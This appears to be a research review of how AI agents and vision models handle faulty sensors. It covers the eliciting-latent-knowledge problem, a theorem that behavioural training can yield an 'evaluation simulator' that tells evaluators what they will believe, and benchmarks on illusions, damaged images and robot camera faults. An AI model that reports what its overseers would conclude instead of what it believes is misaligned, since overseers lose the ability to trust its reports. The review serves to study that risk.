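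An agent can also be honest but handle the fault badly. For example, an agent that hasn't learned about the jam might report "no wind" because that is its best guess. So a test of whether an agent copes with a broken sensor doesn't show whether it would report the fault.

### Honesty and truthfulness

Friedl and colleagues separate the true model of the environment, M*, from the agent's own model, Mᴬ. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of the variable. An answer y is honest if the agent's model gives it at least as high a probability as any alternative ŷ, given what the agent observes:

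Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations), with both probabilities taken from Mᴬ

The paper illustrates the difference with two football referees. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time, and so occasionally makes a false call in good faith. The second believes the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules them. This referee is also honest, but is wrong to blame the channel, because the linesmen's calls are always correct.

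The definition covers only the agent's best guess. If an agent thinks there is a 40 percent chance of tampering, its honest answer to "Has somebody tampered with the camera?" is no. Someone using the camera to guard a diamond would presumably want to know about that 40 percent chance. Friedl and colleagues chose plain assertions because language models mostly make those, and they note that questions about probabilities would need a different definition.

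They also prove that if the agent's observations are enough to determine the answer, then above some level of capability its best guess is always true, so the honest policies and the truthful ones are the same. Developers who can check the answers can therefore reward honesty by rewarding truth, without reading the agent's beliefs, but rewarding honesty remains difficult when they can't check the answers.

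### The impossibility theorem

Next we add the evaluator, the person or system that grades the answers, to the diagram. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

According to one theorem, if evaluators make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because repeating the mistakes earns a higher score. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since the agent can't anticipate them.

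The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take two possible goals, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator will conclude.
2. The evaluator is always right during training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. Imagine an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in all conditions. By step 2, it gets perfect marks in training.
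4. If the training strategy might produce any agent with perfect marks, it might produce this one.
5. In conditions where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer, although its own model supports the right one.

The two theorems together imply that developers who train only on questions they can judge can't be sure which agent they will get. If they add harder questions, they will eventually misjudge some, and if their errors are predictable, the simulator becomes the best possible agent.

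### What the theorem depends on

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which assumes that the strategy is indifferent between all the agents with perfect marks. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if it may produce either of them. With that assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The paper's abstract omits this condition and states the result for any strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour, which is broader than what the proof covers. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, tends to find some solutions more readily than others with the same score, and feedback on behaviour would be enough if it always found the honest agent first.

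The more careful formal definition in the appendix counts a strategy as indifferent if it may produce either agent "for all the developers know". On this reading, the theorem is weaker but much harder to dispute. Developers who don't know which solution their training favours can't be certain of getting an honest agent, even if they would in fact get one.

Christiano and colleagues had already considered whether a preference for simple solutions might lead training to favour the translator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a translator only has to locate facts that the predictor has already worked out. But the human model stays the same size as predictors grow. If a predictor represents the room as atoms, translating that into the number of people present could be very complicated, and at some point simulating a person would be simpler.

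"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes penalising computation time as more promising, because a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge can reuse the predictor's work. One version also penalises reporters that wait for the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. The paper's counterexample is a burglar who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is rigged, it has enough information to determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the burglar will steal it. A reporter trained to answer as early as possible could answer "safe" at that point.

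Because the theorem is only about producing an honest agent with certainty, it is compatible with a strategy that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 or one that succeeds once in 1,000. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), Christiano described small test problems, such as a grid world with a diamond, two cameras and a pressure plate. He saw very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn in these problems, and thought that ordinary training should work. The theorem doesn't address how the odds change for much larger systems, which is an empirical question.

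Friedl and colleagues' paper does not seem to have drawn a published reply yet, but two of its assumptions connect to older disputes. One is that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the vault story, describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Leaving this difficulty out arguably makes the impossibility result stronger, because the problem remains even when both sides use the same variables. But a method that worked under Friedl and colleagues' assumptions might still fail on a predictor that has nothing corresponding to "diamond".

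The formal treatment also stipulates the agent's beliefs by giving it the model Mᴬ. *Two challenges for ELK* objects that beliefs are hard to distinguish from a system's other representations. A predictor that compares plans presumably represents many thefts that will never happen, and a reporter that described one of them would be reporting something the predictor doesn't believe. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed theory of belief for AI systems.

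### Why internal states are a way out

The theorem applies to strategies that can't distinguish between agents with the same behaviour in training. Such agents can still compute their answers differently. The direct translator relies on the predictor's representation of the diamond, while the human simulator relies on the predicted footage. A training score that accounts for this difference can rate the two differently, so step 4 of the proof no longer applies. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, as future work. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about testing finished models. If a model can recognise that it is being evaluated, a finite set of behavioural tests can't uniquely identify its hidden properties, and the most natural remedy is to observe its internal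 computation as well.

Methods the theorem doesn't cover can still fail. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions to ELK and received 197 proposals, many of which used the predictor's internal state. The center's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes and gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

One prize-winning idea is to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. For example, a burglar might put up the screen faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of video. The human simulator answers "stolen" nine times and then switches to "safe", so it would be penalised, while the translator's answer stays the same. However, a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting "not" would then change the internal state only slightly but greatly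 change what it represents, so an accurate translator's answer would jump too.

Reading a fact directly from the network runs into the same ambiguity. A researcher might find a neuron that is active whenever the diamond is in the vault, but the neuron could instead represent "a human would think the diamond is in the vault". Christiano and colleagues think that in a simple case like this, the neuron's connections to other neurons might show which it represents. They worry more about cases in which a familiar concept corresponds to a complicated function of the whole network, because a reporter could then in effect create the structure that researchers are looking for.

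Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid translation altogether. The developers collect cases in which the diamond actually stayed in the vault and look inside the predictor for the explanation of why it predicts a steady image. In a predictor that models physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If a burglar swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the image stays the same for a different reason, and the check should flag the plan without anyone asking the model a question.

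This approach needs a precise definition of "explanation" and a way to find explanations in large networks. In 2022 the center had only a working definition and thought there was a good chance that the search would prove impossible. Finding such explanations is still the core of its research, according to *Returning to ARC*, a later post by its executive director. Other researchers have since built benchmarks based on the vault story that let them test methods of this kind on trained models. The general problem is still hard to measure. In 2026 Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, in contrast to failures such as deception, which have public benchmarks.

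## Tests with visual illusions

Optical illusions are a much simpler way than a guarded vault to test whether a model distinguishes how things look in an image from how they are. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have small fins at their ends. The line whose fins open outwards looks longer, even to someone who has measured both. People who know this give different answers to "Which line looks longer?" and "Which line is longer?" A system that didn't distinguish appearance from reality would have no reason to answer the two questions differently.

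An illusion is not a channel fault, though, because the image file is accurate and the error arises in the human visual system. A VLM processes images differently, so it is an open question whether the lines look unequal to it in any sense. The famous illusions and their explanations also appear all over the internet. A model could recognise the Müller-Lyer figure, repeat the usual explanation that one line looks longer but the two are equal, and so answer both questions perfectly without comparing the lines.

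### Illusions where there are none

Researchers can check for this by changing a figure so that the usual explanation is false. Ullman (2024) drew ten such pictures for *The Illusion-Illusion*, including Müller-Lyer arrows of plainly different lengths and an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. Three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, called most of these pictures illusions. They also called some plain control pictures illusions, though these were meant only to test whether the models could compare two lines or two shades. When the question began by calling the picture a visual illusion, the models reported illusions in nearly all the altered figures.

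Ten figures scored by one person can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. *IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with 19 edited "trap" illusions. GPT-4o got half of the true-or-false questions about them right, no better than guessing, while people got them all right.

*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) used separate questions for how a figure looks and how it actually is, which neither of the earlier tests did. It covered 14 kinds of illusion, including the Ebbinghaus figure, in which a circle surrounded by small circles looks bigger than an equal circle surrounded by large ones. In the paper's fake version of this figure, the circle that looks bigger really is bigger.

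GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of the 28 genuine illusions, and Claude 3.5 did so for 17. The researchers also tested 52 people on some of the images. The most common human answers were right on both questions for only 10 of 16 genuine illusions, so the models seemed to understand illusions about as well as people do. But on fake versions of the illusions they had answered correctly, GPT-4o got both questions right for only 3 of 21, and Claude for none of 17. In almost every other case, the models were right about how the figure appeared but wrong about how it actually was, a mistake people did not make on the fakes.

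Recognition explains only part of this. When the researchers removed the surrounding shapes from the fakes, GPT-4o improved from 3 to 11 of 21, which suggests that those shapes had triggered the familiar explanation. Claude still scored only 2 of 17. It may have tended to call two similar shapes the same.

### Larger differences and later models

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 later models on 27 classic illusions. They altered each figure in ten graded steps so that the compared parts really differ, and they made a matching version of every image, original or altered, without the inducers (the fins, rings or backgrounds that cause the illusion). They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether two lines are the same and whether they are different, and gave credit only if both answers were right.

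GPT-5 scored 92 percent on the original illusions and 4 percent on the altered ones. Without the inducers, its score fell much less, from 97 to 52 percent. Sun and colleagues divide the first drop by the second to get what they call the illusion multiplier:

R = (91.72 − 4.45) ÷ (96.55 − 52.24) = 1.97

An R well above 1 means that the familiar figure itself makes it harder for the model to update its answer. For Claude Opus 4.1, R was 1.01. The paper interprets this as a competition between perception and memory, but it would also fit a model that often answers "the same" and misses differences with or without fins. A model that always gave that answer would get every classic figure that compares two equal parts right and every altered one wrong.

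Telling GPT-5 to ignore its prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered size illusions by 64 percentage points, so it could evidently detect many of the differences. The same instruction lowered its score on the genuine size illusions by 84 points. The inducers may have distorted the comparison once the model actually made it, or the instruction may have made the model answer "different" more often.

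*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) argues that essentially every illusion-like picture in a model's training data is a genuine illusion, so the model learns to associate the layout with the effect. It therefore starts with the wrong prior odds and needs a great deal of visual evidence to answer that the circles in an Ebbinghaus figure are unequal. This explanation fits the GPT-5 results well but does not account for the errors that models make on images without inducers.

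### Twenty-five illusions and eight wordings

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to separate recognition from perception. It uses 300 newly drawn images based on 25 illusions, with varied colours, sizes and positions. Each illusion has four drawings of each of three versions: a normal version, one with the inducers reversed, and a control without the inducing structure. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the fins make the other line look longer.

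Watanabe asked about every image in eight ways:

1. after a false statement that one side is slightly larger;
2. neutrally ("Which line looks longer?");
3. after a warning not to be fooled by appearances;
4. about the physical fact ("Which line is actually longer?");
5. after saying that the figure is an illusion;
6. after saying what kind of illusion it is;
7. after naming it;
8. after stating the truth ("The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?").

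Only the fourth wording is about how things are, while the others are about how the picture looks. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered with extended thinking on and off. With three paraphrases of each wording and 16 repetitions, they gave a total of 460,800 one-word answers, each in a fresh conversation.

| Model and setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers about looks, after hearing the truth | Direction D, after hearing the truth | Illusions where answers followed the stimulus, after hearing the truth |
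|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

The wording of the question made a large difference. The models almost never gave the illusion answer when asked for the fact, but they usually did when asked how the lines looked, even if the prompt had just stated that the lines were equal. Telling them that the figure was an illusion, or naming the illusion, did not reduce these answers. Only the warning did, and it worked best with thinking on.

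The raw percentages are hard to interpret because the words "even so" invite an answer other than "same", and a model might also just like the word "top". Watanabe therefore uses a direction measure for the 13 illusions with two sides to choose from. It ignores answers of "same" and counts how many of the rest name the side the illusion favours:

D = illusion-side answers ÷ (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

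The count combines normal and reversed figures. A model that always says "top" is right for one version and wrong for the other, so its D is 0.5. A higher value means the answers switched sides when the inducers did. Haiku without thinking shows why both versions are needed. It gave illusion answers 71 percent of the time after hearing the truth, but its D was only 0.55, so when it named a side, it was close to picking at random. Sonnet with thinking had a D of 0.85, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.96.

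The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether a still pattern seems to move. Their measure is how much more often the model gives the illusion answer to the illusions than to the controls. Sonnet with thinking had an average difference of 0.33. Across both measures, Watanabe counts an illusion as stimulus-driven if the confidence interval excludes the value expected from a mere preference or from recognising the figure's shape. For two-sided figures, the model must also name a side at least 10 percent of the time. For Sonnet with thinking, 16 of the 25 illusions met this standard, including the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures.

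For four of the other illusions, the models gave the illusion answer almost every time, whether or not the image contained the illusion. They said the control versions of the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings moved or shimmered, and that the control for the Fraser spiral was a spiral. They also reported a triangle in at least 90 percent of trials with the Kanizsa control, whose notched discs faced outwards and so formed no triangle. Sonnet reported this triangle more often in the controls than in the illusions. In a check before the main run, summaries of the models' thinking showed that they named the illusion and its typical answer before they answered.

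The false statements always favoured the side opposite the illusion, yet when the models named a side of an illusion image, they named the illusion side 81 to 87 percent of the time. On control images, Sonnet usually named whichever side the statement favoured, so the illusions seem to have overridden statements it would otherwise have followed. The result is weaker evidence that the illusions swayed Haiku without thinking, which tended to contradict the statement on control images too. It could have named the illusion side just because it read "even so" as a hint that the other side looked larger.

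### Does the model have an appearance of its own?

Two mechanisms could produce Sonnet's answers. In the first, the fins distort the model's internal estimate of the lines' lengths, much as they do in people, and the model corrects for this when asked which line is actually longer. In the second, the estimate is accurate, but the model has learned that people see the line with outward fins as longer, and it gives that answer when asked which line looks longer. Reversing the fins changes the answer in both cases, so a high D rules out a preference for "top" but not a learned rule about fins. Watanabe says the data don't show which mechanism is responsible.

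The evidence is mixed on whether the models' answers reflect what they perceive or what they know about the illusions. In the rotating snakes illusion, people see motion in a still picture, in a direction that depends on the order of light and dark patches. Sonnet with thinking named the predicted direction in 99 percent of its directional answers to the neutral question. But in 92 to 100 percent of trials, the models also said that the control rotated, although people see no motion in it. That looks more like knowledge about the figure than a motion signal. However, the Ponzo, Jastrow and vertical-horizontal illusions are also famous, and Sonnet's answers after hearing the truth did not follow the inducers in any of them. Reciting textbook rules could explain this only if Sonnet applied the rules badly to these three illusions.

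The near-perfect answers about physical facts are also less informative than they seem. In the illusion images with two lines or discs to compare, the correct answer was always "same", and a model that recognised the figure would say that too. The models did detect real differences of 10 percent in control images without the inducers. Haiku without thinking chose the larger side in 77 percent of trials, and the other settings did so in at least 99 percent. But Watanabe did not test real differences with the inducers present, which GPT-5 had failed on.

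Such images could also help to separate the two mechanisms. An experimenter could vary the length of the line with outward fins and ask the model each time which line is actually longer. If the fins distort the model's own estimate and it doesn't fully correct for that, it should judge the lines equal when the one with outward fins is a little shorter. With an accurate estimate, it should judge them equal when they really are, whatever it has learned to say about how they look. Experimenters could also search for the estimate in the model's activations, where researchers have already studied conflicts between images and stored knowledge.

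In either case, Sonnet can distinguish questions about how something looks from questions about how it is, and it keeps the answers separate even when prompts are misleading. Which mechanism is responsible matters when a sensor is faulty. Learning what people say about the Müller-Lyer figure teaches a model nothing about how a robot's scratched lens will distort a table, since nobody has written that down. To deal with the lens, the model would have to represent how the table appears in the image, then discount that appearance because of other evidence.

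### Children, sponges and red milk

Since the 1980s, developmental psychologists have asked children what an object looks like and what it really is. Flavell, Flavell and Green (1983), in *Development of the appearance-reality distinction*, showed preschoolers a sponge that looked like a rock, let them handle it, and asked both questions. Most children aged four to five answered both correctly, but most three-year-olds said that it was a sponge and looked like one.

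A version with milk is more like a fault in a sensing channel. The child sees white milk go into a glass wrapped in a red filter. The experimenter asks whether the milk looks red or white, and then what colour it is "really and truly". Three-year-olds tend to make the opposite mistake here and say that the milk really is red. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes an experiment in which 16 children of each age did four tasks of this general kind and four about other people's false beliefs. One three-year-old, seven four-year-olds and twelve five-year-olds passed the combined set. In *Development of Knowledge About the Appearance-Reality Distinction*, Flavell, Green and Flavell (1986) found that many three-year-olds did not respond to efforts to explain the distinction between appearance and reality.

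These tests have a confound too, but it may hide an understanding that children have, whereas a famous figure can make a model seem to have an understanding that it lacks. In *Do children really confuse appearance and reality?*, Deák (2006) argues that young children often repeat their first answer when an adult asks two similar questions in a row. Some children who were shown a square of fur with a bell attached said that it had a bell and was also made of bell. The children who did this also tended to fail the appearance-reality test, and three-year-olds did much better when they could describe deceptive objects in natural conversation. The smallest model that Sun and colleagues tested had a similar problem, giving the same answer to opposite questions in 47 percent of pairs.

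In *Three-Year-Olds Understand Appearance and Reality*, Moll and Tomasello (2011) think that three-year-olds still have difficulty applying two conflicting descriptions to the same thing at once. Given a chocolate bar and an eraser that looked like one, the children picked "the real" chocolate 69 percent of the time and the thing that "only looks like" chocolate 62 percent of the time, both better than chance. They mostly failed when they had to say both what a single object looked like and what it was.

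A child who passes the milk test has seen the milk without the filter and must remember its real color while it looks red. A VLM given a Müller-Lyer figure has only that one image and whatever it has learned about such figures. The child's success is therefore better evidence of discounting a misleading view, although the adult showed the child the trick before asking about it.

### Misleading photographs

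Familiarity with famous figures matters less in tests that use misleading photographs of ordinary scenes. For *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 such photographs and wrote more than 3,000 questions about them. One photograph shows a van with a grey convertible painted on its side, and the question is whether there is a real convertible in the scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59 percent, both without extended thinking. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.5's score by about 3 to 4 points on each type of question. It helped the large Qwen3.5 model explain illusions but made it slightly worse at detecting what was in the picture. The photographs came from search engines, so the models may have already seen some of them with explanations, which would make these scores too high.

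Zhao and colleagues also asked the models to describe the photographs without mentioning that anything might be wrong. Depending on the model, roughly 30 to 60 percent of the descriptions gave neither the mistaken interpretation nor the correct one. Most of these left out the misleading part of the scene and described something safer, which gave the reader no warning. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for avoiding errors, and that leaving things out is an easy way to do so. A model that had detected nothing odd might produce the same description, so an omission doesn't show that the model detected a problem.

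Acting on a misleading picture is harder still. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mug full of milk that looks upside down because the surface of the milk resembles the bottom of the mug. A model that has to put a straw in the mug may plan to turn it over first, which would spill the milk. The benchmark has 904 photographs with questions about what is really there, and 107 tasks that require the model to plan a series of actions. The planning instructions state a goal and leave the model to work out the physical situation.

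Claude Opus 4.7 answered 70 percent of the open-ended questions correctly, but only 39 percent of its plans would have worked. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model on all three kinds of task, scored 85 and 64 percent. Some of the gap may arise because a plan has more steps that can go wrong, and because the planning tasks use only a subset of the images. A Gemini model also helped write the questions and judged the open-ended answers and plans, which might favour Gemini models. Still, most models did worse when they had to use the true state of the scene in a plan than when asked about it directly.

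More reasoning sometimes improved planning. GPT-5.5 rose from 44 percent at its default setting to 57 percent at its highest reasoning effort, but Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 64 to 58 percent with thinking on. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can introduce unnecessary assumptions and draw a model away from the actual scene. They improved performance by up to 20 percent by prompting some models, and training others, to inspect the visual evidence systematically before answering.

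## Tests with degraded images and failing cameras

The misleading photographs in the previous tests were accurate pictures of odd scenes. A dirty lens or broken camera makes the image itself wrong, so tests with these faults come closer to measuring whether a model can recognise a fault in its sensing channel. Blur, noise and blackouts are also visible in the image, unlike a camera freeze.

### Questions about damaged street scenes

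In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 VLMs about 200 street scenes photographed by the cameras around a car. They damaged the images in 15 ways, including fog, water on the lens, motion blur, compression errors and cameras that returned only black.

Most models' scores hardly changed when the images were damaged. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, averaged 35.4 out of 100 on perception questions with clean images and 35.3 with damaged ones. People's scores on a sample of the questions fell more, from 47.7 to 38.3.

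GPT-4o answered 59.5 percent of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly when every camera was black, compared with 59.0 percent for clean images. Guessing among the three options would give about 33 percent. The questions mention which camera an object appears in and where, and a model can often use this to guess how the object is moving. A steady score on degraded images therefore does not show that a model is robust. The largest Qwen2-VL model did much worse without usable images, falling from 60 to 23.5 percent.

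The models rarely mentioned the damage unless the prompt did. With water on the lens, most answers about important objects included traffic signals and pedestrians that were not visible in the images. When the researchers mentioned the damage in the question, for example by asking about objects "in the snowy day", most models became less accurate. GPT-4o lost 13 points when the question mentioned failed cameras. Some answers now said it was impossible to determine how an object was moving.

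Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have some awareness of the damage. But a model might answer more cautiously because the prompt mentions a camera crash, without having detected anything itself. Adding the same words to questions about clean images would help distinguish the two explanations.

When asked directly what was wrong with the images, GPT-4o identified the problem 57 percent of the time for weather and lighting, 44 percent for sensor failures and 29 percent for water or obstructions on the lens. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model smaller than GPT-4o, recognised motion-related blur about 80 percent of the time. Yet recognising the damage had no visible effect on its other answers, and it kept answering "going ahead" to questions about movement, whatever the image showed.

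GPT-4o sometimes treated motion blur as evidence that the car was driving fast. Software had added the blur, so the model mistook a fault in its sensing channel for a feature of the world. The error was understandable, because blur in a real car's camera often comes from speed.

### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

A model that never mentions damage to an image might still respond to it by becoming less confident. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested this on GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. They added noise, blur or compression at five levels of severity and asked the models to give a confidence percentage with each answer. In one example, GPT-4V correctly saw a tag on a sheep's ear and gave 95 percent confidence. With some noise added, it answered that there was nothing unusual,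 also with 95 percent confidence.

As the damage increased, accuracy generally fell faster than confidence, and the gap between them grew. The models sometimes refused to answer, which is sensible when an image is unreadable, but they did this more readily for blur than for noise. They sometimes mistook noisy photographs for pointillist paintings, which are made of small coloured dots. They had noticed the dots but attributed them to the thing in the picture instead of to the damage. The study used only 78 images, so its exact percentages mean little.

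Stated confidence may differ from the probabilities a model computes for each answer. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, measured the latter in 13 open models. They paired 849 multiple-choice questions with 19 kinds of damage at five severities, and compared each damaged image with its clean original. One of their measures is the gap between confidence and correctness:

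C = |correct − p|

Here p is the probability of the model's chosen answer, and "correct" is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. C is near 0 when the model is confident and right, and near 1 when it is confident and wrong.

Damage turned about 23 percent of the originally right answers into wrong ones, and C rose by 0.679 on average in these cases. If p was the confidence in the original right answer and q the confidence in the new wrong one, C went from 1 − p to q, a rise of p + q − 1. Since p can't exceed 1, the models' average confidence in their new wrong answers was at least 67.9 percent, so they had switched answers without becoming very unsure.

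When the answer stayed right, average confidence fell by only 1.9 percentage points, though individual correct answers can lose support without anyone noticing, as Sui and colleagues stress. Damage also turned 10 percent of the originally wrong answers into right ones, so overall accuracy understates the disruption. These rates would probably be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that three small models answered differently under damage.

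### What newer models can see

More recent benchmarks show that frontier models still make mistakes with good images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of all the questions correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

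Neither benchmark was designed to test damaged images, but both are relevant to deciding whether a surprising reading comes from the camera or the model. A model that misreads some good images should sometimes attribute a surprising reading to its own error. For example, if the model often miscounts, an odd count of coffee mugs is weak evidence of a broken camera.

The most relevant evidence on whether models can identify image damage comes from robotics. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 frames from a robot's camera and asked which of six disturbances, including blur, fog and altered lighting, were present. The stronger models were right more than 90 percent of the time, averaged over the disturbances. Always answering "absent" would have scored about 72 percent, because most disturbances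 were absent from most frames. The models also had example images of every disturbance, so the test shows that they can recognise damage when asked and given examples for comparison, but not whether they would mention it on their own.

### Black frames and frozen frames

A VLA usually doesn't describe what it sees, so researchers have to judge its response to a fault from the robot's behavior. Suh and colleagues tested Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T on simulated tabletop tasks. In each run, either the scene camera or the wrist camera failed at the start and sent black frames or repeated its first frame for the rest of the run, while the other camera kept working. They trained separate versions of each model with and without proprioception, the robot's reading of its own position. Each percentage below comes from 450 runs.

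| Model | Proprioception | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 | No | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | Yes | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | No | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Freezing the scene camera hurt performance much more than blacking it out, even though a frozen frame, unlike a black one, contains some correct information. Wrist-camera faults hurt performance even more, which left little room for a difference between freezing and blacking out.

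A real WidowX arm, running π0.5 with proprioception, showed a similar pattern when putting a block in a bowl. It succeeded in all ten trials with no camera fault, nine when the scene camera's image was black, five when it was frozen, and none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. Ten trials per condition are too few for precise comparisons, but the large differences are hard to dismiss.

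The commands help explain the failures. Suh and colleagues compared each command's direction with that of the command at the same step in a fault-free run, using a similarity score that is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. With a frozen wrist camera, the commands looked normal during the first second, when the median similarity was 0.99 or higher. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, the median was −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T, both with proprioception. Some of that drop is expected, because a robot that has gone off course needs different commands.

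Black frames also made the robot move less. In a subset of the tasks, π0.5's movement commands were about a quarter smaller than normal when the scene camera's image was black, but only slightly smaller when it was frozen. With a frozen image, the robot kept moving at close to full strength based on an old picture, with worse physical consequences. When the wrist camera froze at the start, π0.5 pushed other objects out of place in 43 percent of runs and exerted a large force for at least a quarter of a second in 36 percent. When the wrist camera's image was black, these figures were 5 percent and zero.

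### Why an old image can be worse than none

A frozen frame shows an earlier moment, so unlike a black frame, it can show the gripper or a block in the wrong place. It also resembles the images on which the model was trained, so the model produces reasonable commands for a situation that no longer exists. For example, if the frame shows the gripper 20 centimetres from a block, the command to move closer is correct at first. But the picture never shows the gripper arriving, so the model may keep commanding the same approach after the gripper has reached the block.

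Suh and colleagues tested this idea by discarding the old image. When a simple check detected a frame that was entirely black or identical to the previous one, the system replaced the model's internal representation of that frame with the average representation of many normal images. This average contains no information about where things are now. Yet π0.5's successes rose from 9 to 102 out of 150 runs with a frozen scene camera, and from 0 to 39 with a frozen wrist camera. This improvement is strong evidence that the information in the old frame had misled the model.

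The check is also much simpler than what people usually mean by knowing that a camera is broken. It compares pixels, so it would miss a replayed recording in which the frames differ. But it provides information about the camera that the policy (the part of the system that chooses the movements) was evidently not using.

A frozen image does less harm when it still matches the scene. In some runs, the wrist camera failed only after the gripper had closed. GR00T without proprioception then dropped the object in 43 percent of runs when the image went black, but in only 7 percent when it froze, probably because the frozen image still showed the object in the gripper, which was correct as long as the robot held on. The versions with proprioception rarely dropped the object, and the difference between black and frozen images was too small to be sure of.

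### What the robot's sense of its own position adds

Proprioception raised π0.5's success rate from 9.1 to 28.9 percent when the scene camera's image was black, but only from 0.2 to 5.8 percent when the image was frozen. To find out what visual information proprioception was replacing, Suh and colleagues removed either the robot or the objects from one camera's image without changing the simulation itself. When they hid the robot from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 51 percent of runs with proprioception and 13 percent without it. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, it succeeded in 2.7 percent of runs with or without proprioception.

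This makes sense, because proprioception measures where the arm is, not where the block is. It can supply the arm position missing from a black scene camera's image, but it conflicts with a frozen camera's image, and to use it well a model would have to conclude that the image is out of date. The simulation results suggest that the models rarely did this. The WidowX results are more encouraging, since π0.5 succeeded in five of ten trials with a frozen scene camera when it had proprioception and in none without it. The model may have discounted the old image, or the accurate arm position may simply have improved its commands.

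Simply increasing the weight that π0.5's attention mechanism gave to proprioception didn't work. With a black image from the scene camera, the success rate fell from 25 percent to zero at the strongest setting.

The two cameras can also contradict each other. In a separate test, Suh and colleagues moved an object by 3 centimetres in one camera's picture and left it in place in the other's. When the gripper was within 6 centimetres of the object, changing only the wrist camera's picture typically shifted the models' commands 87 to 95 percent of the way to the object's new position, while changing only the scene camera's picture shifted them 2 to 5 percent of the way. Further away, the scene camera had more influence, especially on π0.5. Relying on the nearer camera for a close grasp is sensible when both work, but it means a faulty wrist camera can misdirect the robot. The models had no way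 to tell which picture was correct, so the test measures which camera they rely on, not whether they would recognise a fault.

### Training with missing images

Another approach is to include camera faults in training. Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 with the scene camera blacked out in 20 percent of the examples. Its success rate with a black scene camera rose from 22 to 94 percent, close to normal. With a frozen scene camera, it rose from 3 to 53 percent, although the training had included no frozen frames.

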